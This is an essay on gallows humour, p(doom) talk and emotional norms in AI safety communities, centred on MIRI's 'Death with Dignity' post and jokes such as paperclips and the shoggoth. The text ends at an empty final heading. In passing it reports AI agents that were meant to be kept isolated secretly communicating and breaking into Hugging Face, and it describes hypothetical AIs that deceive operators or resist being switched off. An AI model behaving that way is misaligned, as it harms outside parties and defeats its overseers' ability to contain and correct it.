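# Gallows humour, doomer identity and emotional norms in AI safety communities

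## Which communities are these, and how did their mood change?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. Some of the people who work in it, and many who organise around it, think AI could cause human extinction, possibly within their own lifetimes. Over about twenty years they have built their own websites, shared houses, employers and slang. They have also found ways to live with the prospect of extinction. They joke about the end of the world, argue over the word "doomer", which some use as an insult and others adopt for themselves, and have unwritten expectations about how frightened a sensible person should look.

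A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In autumn 2026 the journalist Jesse Singal was still explaining how to pronounce it ("pee-doom") to general readers in *Will AI Kill You?*. People with the same beliefs may quote different figures, because some give the overall probability of catastrophe and others the probability if superhuman AI arrives. Somebody who puts 50 per cent on superhuman AI arriving this century, and 40 per cent on catastrophe if it does, has an overall p(doom) of about 20 per cent (0.5 × 0.4), ignoring any risk from weaker systems, but may quote the 40. Timelines are a person's estimates of how soon transformative or superhuman AI will arrive, and "short" timelines mean a few years. Gallows humour is joking about a grave threat by people who believe they are exposed to it, so a sceptic's joke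 about doomers does not count.

### The groups and where they meet

The oldest of the groups formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who was at first enthusiastic about superhuman AI and later became the best-known person predicting that it would end in disaster. In 2000 he co-founded what is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which for most of its history worked on the mathematics of making a very capable AI safe. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning well. Its regulars, known as rationalists, want to overcome their own biases and argue more clearly, and many of them came to share his worry about AI.

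Effective altruism (EA) has a different origin, among philosophers and donors who wanted to use evidence to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of them took up longtermism, the view that the welfare of far-future generations should weigh heavily now, which easily leads to concern about extinction. EA brought grants and career advice to AI safety. Many people on the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came by one of these routes, and they can end up helping to build what they fear. The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in this world and is now one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the leading AI companies themselves grew out of it. Torres added that many of their employees reject its ideas or are unaware of the connection.

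Protest groups arrived last. PauseAI, which began in 2023, wants to halt training of the most powerful systems. Holly Elmore founded its US branch. The protesters share the insiders' fear but not always their manners, and the wider public has even less in common with the insiders. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer, which covers AI and its politics, described the aftermath of a violent attack in 2026. People hostile to AI in general celebrated the attack, while AI safety insiders condemned it and PauseAI disowned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

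These people meet online on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and in person at conferences and especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Singal puts the rationalists' headquarters in Berkeley, a hub where many members live, work and socialise together. The communities' memberships overlap heavily, and some people may be drawn more by the social life than by the ideas. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studied the field, told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but really liked the community.

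The neighbouring field of AI ethics, which concentrates on harms from existing systems, mostly stands outside all this. Both fields took on much of their formal shape from the mid-2010s, but *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces their history further back, to technology ethics, science and technology studies and safety engineering. It also lists four ways their researchers deal with one another: confrontation, disengagement, separate coexistence and attempts at bridging. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, found more disagreement within AI safety itself than an outsider would guess.

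### How the mood changed

Nobody measured the mood of these communities year by year, so an account of it has to rely on what people published, what institutions did and what members told journalists.

The optimism of the early 2010s depended on the belief that superhuman AI was far off. Few people worked on the problem, but a small group of gifted people might do the mathematics in time. Because the danger seemed distant, it was easier to treat as an interesting research question. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled that for a long while people expected human-level AI to be many decades away. She was interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article by the newsletter Obsolete that ran in MIT Technology Review in December 2025.

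By 2021 and 2022, AI systems were improving fast as developers trained ever larger neural networks, a method that MIRI's mathematics did little to make safe. MIRI had already conceded at the end of 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed, and in a post dated April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy. Yet 2022 was also the field's richest year. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was giving it large sums through his FTX Future Fund, until his exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. Some of the most senior people despaired while newcomers were being hired in large numbers, so descriptions of the mood in 2022 depend on whom one asks.

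As public attention to AI grew in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT late the previous year, the question shifted from whether anyone could solve the problem to whether governments might step in. An open letter in March called for a pause in training the largest systems, and in May the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI still expected technical research to come too late, but it took some hope from the shift in opinion and began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. The slang spread too, and according to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of his AI forums asking people for their p(doom).

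Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. Yet the mood was closer to relief than gloom in interviews that Obsolete published that December with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most of them said their timelines had lengthened slightly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and commentators were talking of an AI bubble. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. The interviewees were also frustrated, because officials in Washington were citing the same disappointment as proof that the doomers had been wrong.

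The relief did not last. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI was supposed to be keeping the agents isolated from one another, but they had found ways to communicate. The company learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, Singal writes. Reports of other break-ins followed. In September a young Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over safety, and by the end of the month OpenAI had withheld its newest model on safety grounds. Singal describes a huge number of new people joining the argument at once.

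Singal also responds to an objection from the computer scientist and podcaster Cal Newport, who holds that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders is no sign that they have seen alarming evidence, because rationalists have always talked about AI that way. The record partly supports Newport. The belief that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous barely changed between 2022 and 2026, through good news and bad. But the sense of urgency did change, easing in late 2025 when progress seemed to slow, which is hard to explain if the alarm were only a habit of speech. This suggests that the mood has at least two parts, a stable belief about the danger and a more changeable feeling about how much time is left, though it doesn't settle who is right about the danger.

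### What Ahmed and colleagues observed

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to an ethnography of these communities. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed how tightly the people interested in these ideas clustered, and she told Hendrix that she began the study in 2022 to see what Bankman-Fried's money would do to them. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) lists Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as her collaborators on this research.

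They examined four areas of activity: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They wanted to know how the community sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who gets her reading, career and sense of purpose from a single network. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI), finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on those forums.

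*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Keivan Navaie, 2026) summarises the ethnographers' observations as close-knit networks, shared jargon and a reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk of monoculture. Navaie also coded ten papers on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. This is weak evidence, since one person coded only ten papers and the 95 per cent interval for the share citing such a check runs up to 27.8 per cent. Still, where outsiders seldom check results, readers have more reason to rely on the author's reputation.

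Ahmed and colleagues wrote as critics. Their paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, for which the editors gathered work that had struggled to get published elsewhere and the contributors reviewed one another's papers. The notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, are blunter than the paper and call the community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". A sympathetic observer could describe the same forums and reading groups as people taking a danger seriously together. But the paper's description of the networks does not depend on hostility to them, and insiders have made similar complaints. Transformer, a publication that is not hostile to the field, argued in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2026) that researchers worried about extinction had built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and might have lost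 some of academia's strengths as a result.

Ahmed and colleagues did not study feelings, but the traits they found make it easy for expectations about feelings to take hold. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called such an expectation a feeling rule, meaning a shared sense of what one ought to feel, or appear to feel, in a given situation. Feeling rules need people who see each other often enough to notice when someone breaks one, and at a hub a person's colleagues, housemates and grant-makers may be the same few dozen people. Breaking a rule must also have consequences. In communities that judge people largely by reputation rather than credentials, looking hysterical or complacent may count against a person's judgement in general. The jargon also helps, since p(doom) lets people express a private dread as a number that others can compare with their own.

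Some testimony describes the process at work on matters other than fear. In *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes of Bay Area life on the EA Forum, a character called Adrian gets odd looks at parties for bringing up moral realism and consciousness. He becomes more reserved and fits in better. On LessWrong, he feels pressure to hide that he thinks in parables and free association. LessWrong users also have strong preferences about prose. When a user posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper there, the thread drew three comments. Two were about making such texts easier to read, and the third was the poster's apology for the confusion. If a community can teach its members which topics and paragraph lengths are acceptable, it can presumably teach them how worried to sound, though this is an inference and the vignettes do not show it.

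People can also misread the norm they are adapting to. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most of the roughly 125 alignment researchers surveyed by the company AE Studio did not expect human-level AI within five years, but wrongly believed that their colleagues generally did. A newcomer who followed this supposed consensus would have adopted more urgency than the typical researcher felt.

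### What kinds of evidence there are

Most of the record is posts and comment threads. These show dates and exact wording, and votes give a rough idea of what other readers approved. But they come from people who like to write in public, and readers can't tell whether a bleak joke made its author feel better. Some people also write with outsiders in mind. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links to EA.

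Interviews get closer to what a person thinks, because the interviewer can press for more. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, the interviewer asked participants for their own views rather than other people's, which matters in a community that has long worried about deference. But the questions covered catastrophe scenarios, research priorities and the field's mistakes, and left out how participants were feeling. Obsolete sought out some of the movement's biggest names, who have long practice in talking to reporters. Press reports are good for establishing when something happened and how it looked from outside, but less good for learning about ordinary days. The reporter may also have a stake. Singal donates to EA causes, knows some of the people involved and warns his readers that this may bias him.

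There are few surveys of these communities, and none can draw a random sample because nobody has a list of all the rationalists or effective altruists. Organisers instead post links and count whoever responds. In the 2020 survey of effective altruists that Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* analyses, 465 respondents, or 22.6 per cent, came through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If 80,000 Hours had promoted the link less, the survey's picture of the average effective altruist would have been somewhat different. Such surveys can show that a view is common among respondents, as AE Studio's did for timelines, but showing that living at a hub made anyone more afraid would take repeated measurements of the same people or a comparison group, and nobody appears to have collected either.

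Some studies of joking and burnout among medical staff and emergency workers, and of dread among people who worry about the climate, have comparison groups and proper measures of distress. They can show that a mechanism exists in people under strain, but it may not work the same way in AI safety communities. A paramedic deals with an immediate emergency that is over by the end of the shift, while an alignment researcher faces a possible disaster whose probability is disputed and may stay unresolved for decades.

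## What happened when MIRI announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy?

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, so the institute would help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post drew more than 500 comments, and a year later readers were still arguing about how it had affected people.

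### What Yudkowsky wrote

Yudkowsky began by saying that MIRI had not solved alignment and that he saw little hope in anyone else's work. He thought the schemes of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had no chance of working. Chris Olah's research into the inner workings of neural networks might, he thought, at best let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. He expected that the managers would ask what to do about it, nobody would know, and they would carry on because rivals were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

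It is hard to keep working if you believe that doubling humanity's chances of survival would only take them "from 0% to 0%", so Yudkowsky suggested a goal that people could reach. If everyone is going to die, he thought it more dignified to die after somebody has warned the managers, even if they ignore the warning, than to die because nobody tried to find out. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary by another LessWrong user, explains the psychology. People who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, when they could be doing whatever has the best chance. Ideally they would change that about themselves, but the user thinks the historical record shows this is really hard.

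Most of the post is a conversation with imagined readers, who ask six numbered questions and repeatedly object to the answers. The first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and abandoning a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous," Yudkowsky answers, since giving up would not improve anyone's odds. But he admits that he had fought hardest when survival looked more like a 50 per cent chance, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

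The next reader has a clever scheme and wants to act as if it will work, because if it doesn't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky objects that people never do this only once. They assume away each unpleasant fact they meet, and the world they are planning for becomes less and less likely. Somebody who makes four independent assumptions, each with a 30 per cent chance of being true, is preparing for a world with a probability of under 1 per cent (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). Yudkowsky wanted people to plan for the world they expected, so that they could benefit if he turned out to be wrong about something.

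In another answer, Yudkowsky advises against running through the streets wailing of doom and recommends having a breakdown in private, either in the bedroom or with a trusted friend. He explains that if people who believe in the danger seem unable to control their emotions, others will associate the belief with the behaviour. This is about as explicit a feeling rule as these communities have produced, and it applies only to what others can see. He also rules out lying to keep everyone's spirits up, because people who have been lying to each other can't coordinate if a real chance appears. In several answers he warns against desperate or unethical acts on similar grounds. He thinks they would not save the world, so he sees no reason to give up one's ethics for them.

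In the sixth question, an imagined reader asks whether the post is a joke, since it was published on April 1st. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!", then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got that desperate. The reader is relieved, then confused, and asks how to decide which mental world to live in. Yudkowsky says to figure out what is true, but the reader would rather someone else decided. Yudkowsky responds that lots of very serious people will say human-level AI is thirty years away, and that readers who are persuaded by this will probably be happier and more productive believing it. He then wishes the reader fun and says goodbye.

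### Which parts were the joke

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later posted a clarifying comment, which he said Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed. As far as he knew, the April Fool's parts were the title and the answer to the sixth question, the only passage in which Yudkowsky says he is joking. He described the rest as an honest account of Yudkowsky's views and of an attitude Yudkowsky found motivating.

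Bensinger also addressed what people might think the title meant. He said that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, did think humanity's chances were very low. But MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and included people who put the chance of success at 5 per cent or higher. A year earlier he had surveyed colleagues about the risk, and the five who replied put it at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. According to the Financial Times, Soares was already pessimistic in 2014, when he said there was only a 5 per cent chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI.

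Still, a reader could reasonably have believed the headline, because MIRI's main line of research had largely failed by then and nothing had clearly replaced it. According to MIRI (2025), its strategy did not actually change until early 2024.

Yudkowsky had used the wording before, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, which MIRI published in November 2021. An anonymous participant asked what he would have researchers do if he were in charge. "I don't know," he said. He could only hope for a miracle, meaning some development that broke his model of the situation in a good way, and preparing for one probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events he thought most likely. Readers were already complaining about the tone. One, who wrote of repeatedly having to reassure stressed-out newcomers, wanted MIRI's core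 team to try to solve alignment for neural networks.

### Counting dignity in bits

Yudkowsky has an imagined reader ask what units dignity is measured in. His answer, part joke and part definition, is humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, the log odds are ln(p/(1−p)). Doubling the odds, p/(1−p), always adds ln 2 (about 0.69), or one bit, but the gain in probability depends heavily on the starting point.

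| Survival before | Odds before | Odds after one bit | Survival after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 2 to 9,999 | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |

His example is looser than his log-odds definition. He says a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, which is approximately right when the chance is very low. But if the chance were 50 per cent, doubling it would make survival certain, whereas doubling the odds would raise it only to two in three.

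This way of counting makes work at long odds feel worthwhile, because a bit counts the same whatever the starting odds. Seven bits would raise the chance of survival from 1 per cent to about 56 per cent. Yudkowsky says that if enough people contributed, humanity might not die at all, then tells readers not to get their hopes up. He adds that anyone who earns humanity one dignity point personally dies with a hundred. The joke moves the reward from an outcome nobody controls to a contribution a person can make, which one commenter thought was the kind of reframing people find motivating.

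But a gain in log odds can be a tiny gain in the chance of survival. A bit that raises that chance from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent leaves a 99.98 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a reader who mostly wants to live, or wants their children to, may reasonably feel nothing about it. Yudkowsky didn't entirely behave as if every bit counted equally. He had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed near 50 per cent, where, according to the table, a bit adds about 17 times as much to that chance as it does at 1 per cent.

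Measuring dignity in log odds also creates a technical problem. A commenter compared a certain 0.5 per cent chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The coin toss gives a better chance of survival, averaging 0.55 per cent, but its average log odds equal those of a certain 0.32 per cent chance, so somebody maximising dignity would turn it down. They might also avoid learning anything that could move the estimate sharply either way. Yudkowsky replied that over the long run one should maximise plain probability. He said that maximising log odds was a short-term approach, suited to a time when many small gains were available and no large ones, much as a gambler who expects to keep playing bets only a fraction of the bankroll.

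Christiano, whose work the post had dismissed, disliked most of its wording and disagreed with most of its factual claims, but he liked its use of log odds to measure progress. Suppose a piece of research cuts his estimate of the risk from 20 to 10 per cent and Yudkowsky's from 99 to 98. In percentage points, they seem to disagree about how much it helped. In log odds, the improvement is roughly one bit for each of them, so they can agree on the value of the work while disagreeing about the size of the risk.

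### How readers took it

The best-known reply opened with "Fuck. That. Noise." The writer didn't dispute the odds, but thought that aiming for a dignified death was emotionally the same as giving up, and doubted that anyone would fight as hard for it. Another reader said they had no motivation to work on a problem they were doomed to fail at, and that nobody was interested in working on "dying with dignity", though someone replied that they were interested.

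Some people were badly upset. Adam Zerner, a long-standing LessWrong user, wrote that the post had brought him to tears, and suggested that MIRI's supporters could help by working out guidance on living with the idea that humanity is doomed. One commenter said they were going drinking. Another had heard from three people who lost most of a day or more trying to get the post out of their heads. One reader sent the post to their father, an old man with no idea why anyone worried about AI. He wrote back that no one gets out alive and that they should pray, which the reader said "somehow" helped them cope.

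The post motivated other readers to work on alignment. One wrote that it had convinced them to try to solve the problem because they now saw that they couldn't leave it to the experts, and at least two more described the same decision. About a year later, a commenter guessed that most people who had entered the field since April 2022 had done so mainly because of this post. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that quite unlikely. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also wouldn't say "most", but said it was the post he had seen newcomers cite most often. These impressions come from conversations, which would have missed people who read the post and quietly left the field.

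The post's upvotes are a poor guide to how many people agreed with it. When one user said that seeing it so strongly upvoted made them feel they were going crazy, others explained their votes. One, who put humanity's chance of success at about 30 per cent, had upvoted because they thought people should state their beliefs openly. Another wished they could give Yudkowsky a hug that would actually help, and upvoted instead.

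The sharpest criticism was about responsibility. One commenter accused MIRI of failing to deal with the effect of Yudkowsky's recent writing on the rationalist and EA communities, and wanted its leaders to say officially how that writing related to their strategy. Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, said some people felt abandoned, because Yudkowsky seemed to think that almost everyone's research would fail and they couldn't tell what he wanted them to do instead. Bensinger replied with a list of things to try, including new approaches to alignment and teams that could make use of a lucky break. But he resisted the idea that stating a high p(doom) should face stricter rules than stating a low one, because people with worrying views would then keep them to themselves. He has a point about stating probabilities, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint, which was largely about an institute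 announcing a strategy it did not have.

### Ladish's alternative

Soon afterwards, Jeffrey Ladish proposed a different slogan in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022). He borrowed it from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a card that could still win a game you are losing. A good player who is far behind works out which draws would save them and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish found "dying with dignity" depressing. It made him think of a terminally ill patient, peaceful and no longer fighting, and when he searched for the phrase, the first results were about patients ending their own lives. A Magic player at long odds, by contrast, knows they will probably lose but keeps looking for a way to win.

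Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed. In theory he was right, since both men want to raise the log odds of survival and a perfect reasoner would do the same things under either slogan. But slogans influence how real people act, and commenters under Ladish's post found cases where these two could lead people to act differently.

A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so people who play to the outs they can think of may ruin outs they never noticed. One commenter recommended imagining somebody screaming "YOU WILL NEVER KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS!!" until you fully absorb it. Another pointed out that one out may be that the situation is less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary sensible play is better than gambling on one card.

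This matters most for drastic plans. If you're sure that there is only one way left to win, almost any risk can look justified, whereas asking whether a plan is dignified invites caution. Ladish told readers not to do crazy or violent things, because such plans are mostly stupid and unlikely to work. The commenter who worried about unknown outs replied that a plan to do huge damage is much easier to carry out than a plan to solve the problem, so a few people drawing the wrong lesson would be enough to cause harm. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground. The example is not very reassuring, since the cult still killed people. Someone else doubted that the slogan would scale, because a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to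 their own outs, might well spend much of their time getting in each other's way.

Yudkowsky's slogan may also discourage people from making plans, if every plan appears to have no chance. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant message that all plans would fail had hurt their motivation. Ladish thought too few people were trying to come up with good plans, and that this was a bigger part of the problem than dangerous plans. Which slogan is better therefore depends on whether a person is more likely to despair or to do something reckless. Ladish was very confident that the dignity framing was bad for him and somewhat confident that his own would help people like him, but he was not very confident that it would suit people in general, and nobody seems to have tested either.

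### What the joke allowed

In the post, Yudkowsky wrote that people should be able to talk plainly about their impending deaths, even if some who overheard panicked, but should leave those people "an easy line of retreat". The joke in the sixth question provided one. Anyone who couldn't bear the claim could point to his answer that it was an April Fool's joke, while everyone else could take it seriously.

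Commenters disagreed about whether the April Fool's framing was honest. One said that if Yudkowsky really thought things were this desperate, then telling readers the post was only a preview was a lie, of the kind he condemns earlier in it. Yudkowsky answered that lies are intended to deceive. He said that if he claims to be a teapot, and everyone knows he isn't, we shouldn't use the same word for that as for misrepresenting whether one has a sexually transmitted disease. He added that April 1st was an unusually good day for saying things that can only be said with literally false statements. His critic asked what "everyone knows" in this case. The teapot comparison works only if readers can see which statement is false, and here many could not. When somebody asked whether 90 per cent of readers had understood that the April Fool's line wasn't true, one reply was: "It's not clear to me. Maybe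 it is an April fool joke!"

The confusion went beyond the date. One reader seriously asked how to help with the new strategy. Another couldn't tell whether "0%" meant 0.1 or 0.00000001. Bensinger said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. A newcomer who had clicked because they knew Yudkowsky's essays on rationality asked why everyone there agreed that AI would destroy the planet, and was told that not everyone did. The newcomer later wrote that they had come to see the place as a cult, or at least cult-like. Anna Salamon, a prominent rationalist, loved the post but suggested a more accurate headline, in which Yudkowsky announces on MIRI's behalf that MIRI has adopted the strategy.

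Bensinger came to think the title was a mistake. He had complained about it before the post went up, though he told Yudkowsky that he would rather see it published with a bad title than not at all. Bensinger also regretted the line about a preview, because it sounded too plausible. The April Fools' format protected frightened readers less well than Yudkowsky intended, since it is hard to accept a comforting belief from someone who has just explained why he thinks it is false. It also meant that people who knew Yudkowsky had to vouch for his sincerity. Even Ladish, who had heard him say basically all of it on other days of the year, wrote only that he was "pretty sure" most of it was serious.

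## What do people in AI safety joke about, and does joking help them?

Yudkowsky's April Fool's post was a long, serious essay with a joke at each end. Most jokes in these communities are much shorter, and people make them at parties, in drawings and in comment threads. An outsider usually needs some background to see why they are funny, or even to notice that they are about extinction.

### "What's your p(doom)?"

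The best-known joke is "p(doom)", which treats the end of the world like any other event in statistics, where P(A) means the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a LessWrong comment in May 2009, and for more than a decade it was shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers. In July 2023, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* introduced it to Australians as both a joke and a serious question. That December, Kevin Roose told its history in the New York Times, in *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric*. According to a summary of Roose's article by the media company Valuetainment, the researchers' inside joke had become common in everyday conversation. In 2024, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records.

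Much of the humour is in the casual tone. Levin's *The doom scale*, an opinion piece about working at an AI startup in San Francisco, compares asking people how likely they think doom is to remarking on the weather. At a party in a mansion whose ten residents all work in tech, Kevin, a researcher at a big AI company, asks Levin for her number as if he were asking about her weekend. Diana, a product manager, says that she is at 35 and Kevin is at around 60, but he bought a Tesla this week, so maybe he doesn't really believe it. Diana is teasing Kevin about his sincerity, but the car is weak evidence against it, since an expensive car may be quite sensible for somebody who expects the world to end within a decade. Levin also writes that people with high numbers burn through their money and tell their relatives not to save.

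The people who are asked for their p(doom) most often can be reluctant to give one. *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), a New Yorker article, describes dinner parties given by Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of AI. At one of them Paul Crowley, a cryptographer, gave his p(doom) as "well above eighty per cent". The others didn't want to commit themselves and deferred to Grace, who could narrow hers only to between 10 and 90 per cent. She thought nearly everyone who was honest was equally uncertain. But she also said that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction was unacceptably high, so the wide range made little practical difference to her.

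The numbers people give for p(doom) are hard to compare. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, has put the chance of extinction at about 20 per cent and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50, and either could be called his p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10 to 20 per cent when he takes other people's opinions into account and over 50 when he goes by his own impression. For Yudkowsky, Diana quoted 95 per cent, Marantz 99 and the magazine Arc 99.5. Those figures imply a chance of survival between one in 20 and one in 200, a tenfold difference, but people at a party would take any of them to mean "very high". This ambiguity led Isaac King, a LessWrong user, to write *Stop talking about p(doom)* in January 2024.

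People's p(doom) figures are ambiguous, but a listener can still use them to place someone after a single exchange. Someone who has a figure ready has evidently thought about the subject. Opponents use the term too. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen added "p(Doom) = 0" to his X profile as a joke at the doomers' expense.

The question also lets a stranger bring up extinction without being rude. A tax lawyer who had started reading about alignment wrote on LessWrong about meeting a senior Google scientist while they waited for a train to pass. They talked about the lawyer's electric bike, then about their jobs, and then the lawyer smiled and asked for his p(doom). The scientist said it was very low. Readers disagreed about what this showed, since a senior Google scientist would be unlikely to tell a stranger that he thought his work might kill everyone.

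### Paperclips, a monster and the Torment Nexus

The paperclip joke comes from a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom published in 2003, in which a very capable AI has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI doesn't want to hurt anybody, but it has reason to kill people because they might switch it off and because it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips. Arc quotes Yudkowsky's short version, in which the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom chose a silly goal to show that a catastrophe doesn't require an evil one. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned the idea into *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI and starts by selling paperclips one at a time.

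This background explains a prank on OpenAI. McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), in *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that an employee of its rival Anthropic had sent OpenAI's offices thousands of paperclips in the shape of OpenAI's logo. Their article appeared in November 2023, in the week when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Harikrishnan (2023), in *Rival Prank*, a short account based on that article, interprets the delivery as a criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. The headline names Anthropic as the sender, but the text attributes the prank to one employee, and nothing suggests that the company had approved it. Someone who had never heard of Bostrom might have missed the joke. Anthropic was building the same kind of AI, so the same joke could have been made about it.

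The shoggoth is a joke about how developers make chatbots. They first train a neural network to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing, and the result can imitate almost anybody. Then they use people's ratings to reward it for helpful and polite answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. At the end of December 2022, a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew the raw network as a shoggoth, a shapeless, many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Next to it was the same monster after the extra training, holding up a small smiley-face mask. Tetraspace later told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that Lovecraft's creatures are dangerous because they are indifferent to humans, and that powerful AI might be too. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for Roose, and an AI researcher congratulated him on glimpsing the shoggoth.

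The Torment Nexus joke came from outside these communities. In November 2021 the comedy writer Alex Blechman joked on Twitter about a science-fiction author who invents a Torment Nexus as a warning, and a technology company that proudly announces it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. People in AI safety recognised the story. Levin writes that Altman and OpenAI's senior researchers had been devout believers in Yudkowsky and founded the company because of his warnings.

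Some insiders have aimed the joke at Yudkowsky himself. One LessWrong critic renamed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, "Don't Create the Torment Nexus II". The critic argued that the movement Yudkowsky popularised had mainly produced OpenAI, which he calls a catastrophe, and funding for safety professionals, most of whom he thinks are dishonest. He also thought nobody at MIRI had properly worked out why it had turned out this way. Altman made a similar point in early 2023, when he posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Marantz reports that people couldn't agree whether Altman was complimenting Yudkowsky or trolling him.

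### House parties and whimsy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who is probably the most widely read rationalist blogger, has written a series of satires called "Bay Area House Party" since 2022. The narrator reluctantly attends party after party and meets people with dreadful ideas for startups. In an instalment from around the start of 2026, a guest called Lucy has replaced all her employees with 74 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and then replaced herself with another copy to supervise them. Profits are up 20 per cent, according to her accountant's Claude Code. Someone at the party recommends a book called "Regardless Of Whether Or Not Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". Most of Alexander's targets are local fashions, such as prediction markets and unlicensed slimming drugs, so only some of the jokes count as gallows humour.

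"Dying with whimsy", a LessWrong post whose title plays on MIRI's "Death with Dignity", is closer to an advice column. The writer expects AI to transform the world within about one to four years and puts the odds of disaster at 50:50. They find both despair and frantic activity understandable, and advise readers to do whatever useful work they can without burning out, but also to sing karaoke, go on the trip they have been putting off and wear the cat ears they always wanted. The footnotes add that readers who need a respectable reputation, such as those in politics or law, may want to skip the cat ears, and that everyone should avoid physical danger and sort out their plans for cryonics (having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival), since things might still turn out fine.

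### What a joke can do when the threat is real

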